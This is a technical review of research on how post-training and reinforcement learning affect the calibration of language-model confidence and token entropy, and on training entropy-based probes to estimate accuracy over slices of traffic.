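Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Such answers have low entropy at almost every token. Base models gave 38 to 104 of these confident wrong answers, and the post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many.

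Those multiples overstate the change in reliability, because post-trained models also gave more confident answers that were right. The counts can be turned into the share of answers that were wrong at each level of confidence:

| Model | Confident answers wrong: base | Confident answers wrong: post-trained | Other answers wrong: base | Other answers wrong: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 25% | 53% | 69% |
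| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 26% | 59% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 11% | 48% | 69% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3% | 11% | 46% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 23% | 56% | 78% |

After post-training, confident answers were still right far more often than less confident ones, so confidence remained largely useful for ranking answers. But at the same level of confidence, answers were three to ten times as likely to be wrong as before post-training. A probe trained on the base model's answers would therefore greatly overestimate the post-trained model's accuracy.

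Repeated sampling didn't help much. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to the questions that post-trained models had got confidently wrong, the models repeated the same false answer for 68 per cent of the errors. The researchers report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for post-trained ones, but this was in their analysis of confident errors, which are the hardest case for any method based on disagreement.

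Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. To separate the template's effect from that of the training, Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the plain prompts used for the base models. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, and they conclude that the training accounts for most of the increase. Their counts don't support this, because removing the template eliminated 85 per cent of the increase for Llama-3-8B, 66 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 49 per cent for Mistral-7B. The counts are also somewhat unstable, since Qwen3-8B with its template made 1,768 confident errors in the first comparison and 924 in this one. The experiment does show that both the training and the template matter, so changing the prompt format alone can shift a model's confidence.

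*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models when asked for their confidence, whatever the template. One proposed reason is that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so training towards high scores rewards confident guessing (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). This is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result.

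Huang and colleagues found stronger evidence by limiting how far a common form of preference optimisation could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. In Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35 per cent compared with the standard method, so the unlimited gap was at least part of the cause.

Post-training can also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the results of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, which included tasks where the model had to evaluate its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 0.809. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.034 after fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Huang and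 colleagues' earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning reduces entropy in a Llama model on factual questions, because examples of fluent answers and examples of self-evaluation teach different things.

### The fall of entropy during reinforcement learning

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of successful solutions more probable and those of unsuccessful ones less probable. The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

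Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, applied three such algorithms to eleven open models. Entropy fell by 73 per cent in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and 76 per cent of the eventual improvement in accuracy came in the same period. They fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with the formula

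$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and dataset. Performance rises as entropy falls and reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero.

Cui and colleagues derived why entropy falls during training. It falls when training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and rises when training rewards unlikely ones. In their runs the first effect nearly always dominated, and its measured size matched the changes in entropy. They tested this explanation by limiting how much training could update the tokens that contributed most to the effect. They report that this kept entropy more than ten times higher than in ordinary training, while average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters.

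The formula therefore applies only to training without entropy control. Two versions of a model can differ tenfold in entropy, and the higher-entropy version can be more accurate. The same entropy value can correspond to different accuracy in different versions, so a probe needs new labelled responses after each round of reinforcement learning.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they held entropy near its original level during GRPO training, accuracy on competition problems kept rising and ended higher than when they left entropy uncontrolled. Across the stages of training, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.09 on MATH500 and 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. One could therefore infer little about the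 model's accuracy from its average entropy without also knowing the task.

They also compared the average logprobs of correct and incorrect responses. Training raised both and narrowed the gap between them. To test whether the fall in entropy was involved, they added a term to the training objective that pushed entropy up or down. Across four settings, the model became more overconfident as entropy was pushed down and less overconfident as it was pushed up. This is good evidence that the loss of entropy and the loss of calibration go together within one model. It doesn't show how much AUROC falls, because a smaller gap between the two averages can separate correct from incorrect responses just as well if the values around each average are also less spread out.

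In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) isolated one cause of overconfidence. They trained models to predict the probability of outcomes that involve chance, such as the results of biological experiments. Training with GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while training with PPO or RLOO kept them well calibrated. GRPO divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation, and removing this step fixed the overconfidence. The experiment covered predicted probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes, so the same change may not restore the link between token entropy and errors in a long solution.

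Other explanations are less well tested. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) argues that the GRPO update rule favours increases in probability over decreases. The rule also gives every token in a solution the same credit, so a good result makes the irrelevant tokens more probable too. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) instead attributes the overconfidence to the starting model. If nearly all of that model's sampled solutions already end in a very confident decision, reinforcement learning has few or no cautious solutions to reward. Both explanations fit the observed overconfidence, and both could be true.

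### Tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and it is unclear where in the chain confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions, one with reinforcement learning, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model grades each token written by the model being trained. They measured confidence from the logprobs of the top k tokens, with higher values when one token dominates.

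When confidence before the first token of reasoning was used to predict whether a model would solve a problem, the average AUROC was 0.59 for the original model, 0.64 after distillation, and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, then, the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Confidence is still informative when the AUROC is this far below 0.5, because a probe trained on that model could learn to reverse the sign, but a probe trained on the original model would apply the wrong sign.

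Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, either from all of them or from only the most confident tenth. Using only the most confident tenth raised accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent for the reinforcement-learning version, but lowered it from 59.8 to 54.4 per cent for the fine-tuned version and from 58.5 to 53.5 per cent for the distilled version. Later in the reasoning, the distilled model's incorrect solutions could even have higher confidence than its correct ones. Averaging confidence over the whole trace combines stretches where it is informative with stretches where it is useless or reversed.

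The training method probably caused these differences, because the study design was controlled. However, the study covers one small model and only mathematics, and three of the four benchmarks have a few dozen problems each.

For *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 responses from six reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on responses to 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested them on six other datasets covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general knowledge. They left out repeated sampling because generating many long chains per question would have taken too much computation.

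| Signal | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Best classifier on hidden states | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Best classifier on the text itself | 0.672 | 0.160 |

All of these scores are low. Statistics of token probabilities came within about 0.03 of the best method, so recognising a wrong answer in an unfamiliar field was hard for every method tested, not just for entropy-like signals. A calibration error of 0.178 matters more for slice estimates, because predicted probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average. Some of those errors could cancel out over a slice, but if they were mostly in one direction, the slice estimate would be off by nearly as much.

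### Unexplained differences between ready-made models

The controlled experiments show that post-training can change the link between confidence and correctness within one model, but they don't explain why the link is stronger in one ready-made model than in another. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found large differences among their nine models, both in the accuracy of slice estimates and in whether entropy tracked conversation quality at all. They say they haven't identified which features of a model's architecture or training are responsible.

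Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of inaccurate slice estimates. Qwen3 models were trained with GRPO, and Qwen3-8B was among the models with the least accurate estimates. But the nine models also differ in size, training data and writing style, so this comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. Li and colleagues also found that confidence over a complete solution was most useful in the model trained with reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the idea that such training always makes confidence less informative. A direct test would be to train several versions of one model in different ways, fit a probe to each and compare the errors of their slice estimates.

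## Turning an entropy trace into a predicted probability of correctness

The entropy profile replaces a response's entropy trace with a fixed list of statistics. The choice of statistics limits what a probe can learn. One of them, the sum of the entropies, depends on the response's length as much as on the model's uncertainty.

### The statistics in the profile

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compute eleven statistics from each trace. The table shows them for an invented six-token response with entropies of 0.02, 0.69, 0.05, 0.10, 1.20 and 0.04 nats, and for a twelve-token response in which each of those values occurs twice.

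| Statistic | What it measures | Six tokens | Twelve tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The most uncertain step | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Mean | The average step | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation | Spread around the mean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10th percentile | The most certain steps | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 25th percentile | Fairly certain steps | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50th percentile (median) | The middle step | 0.075 | 0.075 |
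| 75th percentile | Fairly uncertain steps | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90th percentile | The most uncertain steps | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Skewness | Lopsidedness | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Kurtosis | Weight of extreme values | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Accumulated entropy | The sum over all steps | 2.10 | 4.20 |

Skewness is the average of the cubes of the entropies after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the cube, and some software then subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution has a value of zero. Programs also compute percentiles differently, which matters for a trace this short but hardly for one with hundreds of tokens.

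The mean is almost five times the median because two of the six tokens account for 90 per cent of the total entropy. Repeating the six values once doubles the accumulated entropy but leaves the other ten statistics unchanged, since they depend on the distribution of the values, not their number.

The revised version of the study also gives the probe six scores based on the tokens the server sampled. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their negative log-likelihoods, which are the logprobs with the sign reversed, are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22. The average is 0.34, the maximum 0.69 and the sum 1.02. The minimum probability is 0.5, and the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.71. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, is 1.41, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had chosen evenly among 1.41 tokens at each step.

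Perplexity and the geometric mean can both be calculated from the average negative log-likelihood, so all three rank responses identically. The minimum probability and the maximum negative log-likelihood also give the same ranking as each other. The 17 statistics therefore provide only 14 different rankings.

### What the profile discards

Reversing a trace doesn't change its profile, so a response that starts uncertainly and settles on an answer can have the same profile as one that starts confidently and becomes uncertain. The profile also doesn't record which token was uncertain, so 1.20 nats at a digit that determines the answer counts the same as 1.20 nats at a choice between "so" and "therefore".

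Averaging can also hide a single bad step in a long response, because the other tokens dilute it. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), models had to copy strings of increasing length. The probability of a correct copy stayed high for one string and collapsed for another, yet the perplexities of the two strings grew closer together. The maximum in the entropy profile partly protects against this, because adding tokens doesn't lower it.

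The features can also preserve some of the order of the values in a trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) uses the mean uncertainty of the early, middle and late parts of each trace, the slope of a line fitted to the trace, and how well the line fits. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct responses than in incorrect ones. Logistic regression on 30 such features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 for five small models on GSM8K, but 0.52 to 0.80 on the logic puzzles of ProntoQA. Some of the features require access to the model's weights, but classifiers that used only one kind of uncertainty, such as entropy, still reached an AUROC of up to 0.78.

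This doesn't establish that order adds much, because Grünefeld and colleagues compared their features with a single averaged score, not with a full set of statistics that ignore order. For Llama-3.1 8B on GSM8K, their 30 features had an AUROC of 0.783, while accumulated entropy alone had 0.788 in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests. The two studies sampled responses differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a large benefit.

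Keeping every token position separate works only when all answers have the same format, because in free text the tenth token has a different role in every response. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, kept positions separate for a model that matches names in tables to database entries. Their features included the entropy and the highest probability at each of the first ten tokens. Their random forest predicts how much ten sampled answers would vary, not whether an answer is right. This needs no labels, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time, which made up 10 per cent of all cases for one of their models.

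### How well single statistics separate right from wrong

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured how well each statistic separates correct from incorrect responses when used alone. The table shows the AUROC of four of them on the MATH benchmark:

| Model | Mean | Maximum | 10th percentile | Accumulated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
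| Ministral-3 8B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Accumulated entropy was the best of the 17 statistics for seven of the nine models. The exceptions were Phi-3.5-mini, where the 10th percentile was slightly better, and Qwen3 8B, where no statistic worked well. Qwen3 8B's poor result is puzzling because its accumulated entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 on both GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and the smaller Qwen3 4B had the highest value in the table. The researchers do not explain it.

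The strong result for the 10th percentile is surprising because that percentile describes the tokens the model was most certain about. The suggested explanation is that a higher value reflects uncertainty throughout a long derivation rather than at a few isolated steps.

Skewness and kurtosis were the least dependable. The AUROC of kurtosis was 0.86 for GPT-OSS 20B on OlympiadBench but 0.40, worse than chance, for Gemma-3 12B on MATH. These differences are the main reason to give a probe several statistics and let it learn which ones matter for a particular model.

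### How length enters

Accumulated entropy is the mean entropy multiplied by the number of tokens. For Llama-3.1 8B on MATH, the mean was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.56, while the sum reached 0.89, so most of the separation must have come from length. The effect was even clearer for GPT-OSS 20B, where summing the tokens' negative log-likelihoods instead of averaging them raised the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.91.

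Incorrect solutions tend to be long because hard problems take more steps and because a model that is stuck may start over or repeat itself. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), incorrect responses to MATH problems averaged over 6,000 tokens and correct ones under 3,000. In *U-Space* (2026), the lengths of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily, so length is more useful for judging a group of responses than a single one.

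A limit on response length can exaggerate this pattern. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro stopped each response to a science or mathematics question at 2,048 tokens. A solution cut off there usually has no final answer, so it is both wrong and among the longest. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses were longer even well below the maximum length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed 32,768 tokens, and length alone still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on a 500-problem version of MATH.

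An answer's length could reflect the difficulty of the question or the failure of that particular attempt. To separate these, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) sampled each question 100 or 256 times and compared the lengths of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. In reasoning models, shorter answers were more often correct. In most non-reasoning models, the lengths hardly differed, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was an exception. Length in most non-reasoning models therefore mainly reflects difficulty, which is useful for estimating a slice's accuracy because a slice full of hard questions should get a low estimate.

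Length predicts correctness less well when the type of task changes. Across eight models, Althoubi found that the AUROC of length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on other benchmarks than on MATH, the largest or nearly the largest drop of any signal tested. The AUROC of length was 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

AUROC understates the problem for slice estimates because it only compares responses within a benchmark. Suppose a probe has learned from mathematics that a sum of 150 nats usually means failure. A well-written report of 3,000 tokens with a mean of 0.10 nats per token has a sum of 300 nats, so the probe would probably predict that it is wrong. A new instruction to explain answers more fully could lower the estimated accuracy in the same way. *U-Space* tested a similar change by inserting extra reasoning tokens while keeping the question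 and final answer fixed. The uncertainty scores still changed, in directions that depended on how each score combined the tokens.

One way to check a signal is to remove the part that length can predict and measure what remains. Althoubi did this for a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait". For Qwen3-8B on MATH problems, the count's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.47, so the count had been little more than a measure of length. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro did not make this correction for accumulated entropy when they compared single statistics, although they tested length separately on conversations.

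Length can also distort the labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared seven ways of deciding whether an answer is correct. Methods that count the words an answer shares with a reference often penalised long answers. Under those methods, response length looked like a competitive predictor of correctness, but it came last when a judge model did the scoring. A probe trained on biased labels learns the bias, and a test set labelled the same way doesn't reveal it. The risk is smaller for mathematics, where only the final answer has to match.

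### The effect of temperature

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's test of Phi-3.5-mini at four sampling temperatures, on 500 MATH problems, covered the other statistics as well. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the three random seeds at each temperature:

| Statistic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66–0.70 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.65–0.69 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.75–0.77 |
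| Maximum | 0.71–0.72 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 10th percentile | 0.81–0.83 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Accumulated entropy | 0.79–0.82 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.81–0.82 |

The mean, standard deviation and maximum became better at separating correct from incorrect responses at higher temperatures. Accumulated entropy and the low percentiles barely changed and were the best statistics at every temperature. The test covered only one model and one benchmark.

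### Training the probe

Training requires responses already labelled as correct or incorrect. For the science and mathematics questions, a judge model compared each final answer with the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,000 of these labels by hand and agreed with 99 per cent of them.

The statistics have very different scales, so the researchers standardised each one by subtracting its mean over the training responses and dividing by its standard deviation. If accumulated entropy averages 60 nats in the training data with a standard deviation of 30, a response with 105 nats gets a value of 1.5. New traffic needs the same training mean and standard deviation, because standardising each slice by its own mean would erase the differences between slices that the method is meant to detect.

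They tried three kinds of classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each standardised statistic $x_j$ by a learned weight $w_j$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a probability:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_mx_m)\right)}$$

Suppose the constant is 1 and the weights are −0.8 for accumulated entropy and −0.5 for the maximum. A response with standardised values of 1.5 and 0.4 has a total of 1 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.40.

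The random forest averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree puts a response through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether accumulated entropy is above 80 nats, and returns the share of correct answers among the training responses that had the same test results. The third option was a neural network with one or two hidden layers of at most 20 units.

Logistic regression and random forests behave differently on responses unlike any in the training data. If a response has ten times the accumulated entropy of the longest training example, logistic regression with a negative weight on that feature pushes the predicted probability of correctness towards zero. A random forest treats the response like the most extreme training examples, because its trees have no split thresholds beyond them. The forest's prediction is therefore less extreme, but it is based on no more evidence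 about such responses.

The researchers chose settings for the forest and the neural network, such as tree depth, by the best AUROC in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the labelled data and tests on the remaining fifth. AUROC is a slightly odd criterion for slice estimates because it measures only ranking, which can be good even when the predicted probabilities are too high or too low.

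A probe may not need many labels. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained similar classifiers on up to 17 uncertainty scores. Performance usually levelled off at 200 to 300 labelled short answers for logistic regression and 300 to 500 for tree-based methods. These figures apply to ranking answers from the same dataset, so an operator with varied traffic would probably need more.

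### Class balancing and calibration

Class balancing gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer in the training data. If 800 of 1,000 training responses are correct, each incorrect response counts four times as much as each correct one. This prevents a classifier from doing well simply by predicting "correct" almost every time, but it also shifts the probabilities. Let $\pi$ be the share of training responses that are correct and $q$ the chance that a particular response is correct. An otherwise perfect classifier trained with balancing returns

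$$q_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{q(1-\pi)}{q(1-\pi) + (1-q)\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.8$, a response with a 0.8 chance of being correct gets a predicted probability of 0.5, and one with a 0.9 chance gets 0.69. The ranking stays the same, but the average prediction over a slice is far too low. The operator can correct this by reversing the formula or by recalibrating the probe on responses in their natural proportions. If half the training responses are correct, balancing doesn't change the predictions.

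When traffic shifts, a probe trained on easy questions without balancing will tend to predict that most new responses are right. Balancing could help by removing that tendency, but it builds in a base rate of 50% instead, which has no better basis for an unknown slice.

Isotonic calibration corrects the probabilities using labelled responses that the classifier didn't train on. It looks for the best-fitting rule under which a higher score never leads to a lower probability. Suppose there are 100 held-out responses at each of four scores:

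| Classifier's score | Share correct | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.900 |

Responses with a score of 0.6 were right less often than those with 0.4, so the procedure merges the two groups and assigns both the share correct across the two. Over these 400 responses, the average calibrated probability equals the share correct. If the held-out responses have the natural mix of right and wrong answers, calibration also undoes the shift from balancing. With only a few dozen labels, though, the steps in the fitted curve mostly reflect chance.

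Temperature scaling, a simpler method, learns a single number that makes all predictions more or less extreme. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applied it to the confidence GPT-4.1 stated in its answers. Expected calibration error fell from 0.322 to 0.016 on one set of factual questions, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA, a harder set. A classifier with more features reduced the SimpleQA error to 0.040.

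Balancing and isotonic calibration each learn a correction from a particular set of responses, and that correction may not fit a new slice. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's experiments on unseen benchmarks, neither method changed the typical error of the slice estimates much.

### Learned and untrained scores when queries change

An untrained score, such as the average logprob, can't overfit to a training set because it isn't fitted to one. Several 2026 studies examine whether this makes it more reliable than a trained estimator when the queries change.

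*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of untrained scores. Nguyen trained a logistic regression on about 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to predict whether a small model would answer correctly. On new questions from the same test, the regression's AUROC averaged 0.66 over three models, compared with 0.68 for the average logprob. On TriviaQA, the regression's AUROC fell to 0.55, close to guessing, while that of the average logprob rose to 0.78.

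However, Nguyen's trained estimator used only query features. Its input was an embedding, a list of numbers representing the question's meaning. It could learn which topics in MMLU-Pro were difficult, but that knowledge was useless for trivia. An entropy-profile probe uses generation features, which come from the model's output. Nguyen's experiment is therefore good evidence against predicting accuracy from the question alone, but little evidence for or against training on entropies.

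Chauhan and colleagues did use generation features in their classifiers. They trained each classifier on one dataset, such as a collection of mathematics problems, and tested it on another from the same field. The classifiers beat the best single score in 23 of 28 such tests, and moving to the new dataset never lowered AUROC by more than 0.03. The comparison favored the single score, because the researchers picked the best one using the test data, which an operator couldn't do.

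Most of those classifiers relied on ten additional sampled responses per prompt. When Chauhan and colleagues restricted the classifiers to six scores based on token probabilities and entropies from a single response, they beat the best single score in only 11 of 20 cases, even without any shift. These six scores are the closest match to an entropy profile in the study. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the scores are too similar to each other for combining them to help much.

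Greater shifts seem to remove the benefit. Althoubi trained a combination of six generation signals on MATH problems, including token entropy, response length and agreement among eight sampled answers. On four other benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was no higher on average than that of agreement alone. Another of the signals was the answer's logprob, and a high value counted in favour of correctness when Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode was off but against it when reasoning was on. An operator who offers both modes should probably train a separate probe for each.

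Althoubi's calibration results are more worrying for slice estimates. When a combination trained on Gemma-3 models was applied to Olmo-3 models, the expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one trained on Olmo-3. Ranking suffered much less in most such transfers. Retraining the probe for each model avoids this particular failure, but the result is a warning that a probe can rank responses well even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

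Some trained estimators combine both kinds of feature. Mbacke and colleagues' classifier used existing uncertainty scores and the language model's record on the 20 most similar past queries. It had a higher AUROC than the untrained scores in almost every test on familiar data. They didn't test it under shift, where the record on past queries could be misleading in the same way as Nguyen's embeddings.

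A pooled AUROC can also make a trained estimator look better than it is. In *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026), trained estimators clearly beat the average negative log-likelihood when all answers were pooled. The advantage was less consistent when each level of the taxonomy counted equally, so part of it may have come from the estimators learning which levels are hard.

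Untrained scores aren't a safe fallback for long responses either. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested a range of them on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. The probability of the whole response worked best for short answers, but every score performed close to chance on long ones.

An untrained score can rank responses well without estimating accuracy. Nguyen rescaled logprobs to between 0 and 1 with hand-chosen constants, which is harmless for ranking but doesn't make the results probabilities. The operator needs labelled responses to turn scores into an accuracy estimate, whether to train a probe on 17 statistics or to set the single threshold that ATC requires.

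## When the average prediction equals slice accuracy

A slice estimate equals slice accuracy when the probe's errors cancel over the slice. Whether they cancel depends on how the slice differs from the probe's training data, which an operator can't determine from unlabelled responses alone.

### The bias of a slice estimate

Let $y_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The error of the slice estimate is the average gap between prediction and correctness:

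$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - y_i)$$

Suppose three responses have predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and only the last one is wrong. Subtracting 1 from the prediction for each correct response and 0 for the wrong one gives gaps of −0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. The average gap, 0.03, is the difference between the estimate of 0.70 and the accuracy of 0.67.

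Some of this error is luck, because a response with a 70 per cent chance of being right still turns out either right or wrong. To set the luck aside, let $m(x)$ be the long-run share of correct responses among those in the slice with profile $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probe's prediction for that profile. The bias is the average difference between them over the slice's traffic:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{slice}}\left[q(x) - m(x)\right]$$

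The error due to chance has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is five percentage points for 100 responses and half a point for 10,000. The bias doesn't shrink with more data. If a probe's predictions for a slice are eight points too high on average, the accuracy estimate will still be about eight points too high with a million responses.

The bias is zero if the probe is calibrated on the slice. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves this by grouping the examples by their predicted value. Suppose 60 responses in a slice have a prediction of 0.9 and 54 of them are correct, while the other 40 have a prediction of 0.5 and 20 are correct. Within each group the prediction equals the share correct, so the average prediction equals the slice's accuracy, 0.74.

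The estimate can be correct even when the predictions aren't calibrated. If only 51 of the 60 and 23 of the 40 were correct, the first prediction would be too high and the second too low, but the accuracy would still be 0.74.

Predictions can be calibrated on all traffic together and still give the wrong accuracy for a slice. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answers all receive a confidence of 0.8. Eighty per cent are correct, and the other 20 per cent all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is zero, but for a slice made up of those time conversions, the estimated accuracy would be 80 per cent when the true accuracy is zero. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro note that the slice estimate converges to the true value if the probe is well calibrated, which for their purpose has to mean calibrated on each slice separately.

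### Labels and sampling

Even an unbiased probe can produce a misleading figure if its labels measure the wrong thing or the operator's sample leaves out part of the slice. Write $\bar q_{\text{sample}}$ for the average prediction over the responses the operator has logged, and $\bar q$, $\bar y$ and $\bar w$ for the averages over the whole slice of the predictions, the labels a checker would give, and the quality the operator cares about. Then

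$$\bar q_{\text{sample}} - \bar w = (\bar q_{\text{sample}} - \bar q) + (\bar q - \bar y) + (\bar y - \bar w)$$

The sampling gap, $\bar q_{\text{sample}} - \bar q$, is a problem when responses are missing for reasons related to their quality. Suppose a server fails to log responses that time out. These make up a tenth of the slice and are 40 per cent accurate, while the rest are 85 per cent accurate. A perfect probe's average prediction on the logged responses is then 85 per cent, but the accuracy of the whole slice is 80.5 per cent.

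The labelling gap, $\bar y - \bar w$, arises when a checker rewards something other than what users need. For example, it might accept a support answer that matches the company's help page even though the page is out of date. Entropy analysis can't detect either gap, so an operator has to look for them in the logging system and the labelling instructions.

The probe's own bias, $\bar q - \bar y$, is the part that depends on how well the link between entropy and correctness carries over to a new slice.

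### Averaging without good ranking

A probe can estimate the accuracy of every slice perfectly without distinguishing correct from incorrect responses within any of them. For example, suppose a probe predicts 0.9 for every response in a slice with 90 per cent accuracy, and 0.5 for every response in a slice with 50 per cent accuracy. Both estimates are exact, yet the AUROC within each slice is 0.5. If each slice has 100 responses, pooling them raises the AUROC to 0.74, entirely because the probe gives higher predictions to the more accurate slice.

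Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested whether probes that rank responses well also estimate slice accuracy well. They trained probes on two pairs of benchmarks, GSM8K with OlympiadBench and MATH with SciBench, and applied each pair's probes to the other eight benchmarks. For every combination of model and unseen benchmark, they compared the error of the slice estimate with the probe's AUROC on single responses. The $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other explains, was 0.005 for the first pair and 0.097 for the second. A probe's AUROC on a benchmark was therefore almost useless for predicting how well it estimated that benchmark's accuracy. Some estimates were close even though the ranking was near chance.

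Their explanation is that the entropy statistics are noisy but calibrated, so the noise cancels out in the average. This explains the good estimates but not the bad ones. On a slice of 500 responses, chance error has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, and the average error was larger than that for every model they tested. Most of the remaining error must be bias, which AUROC doesn't measure.

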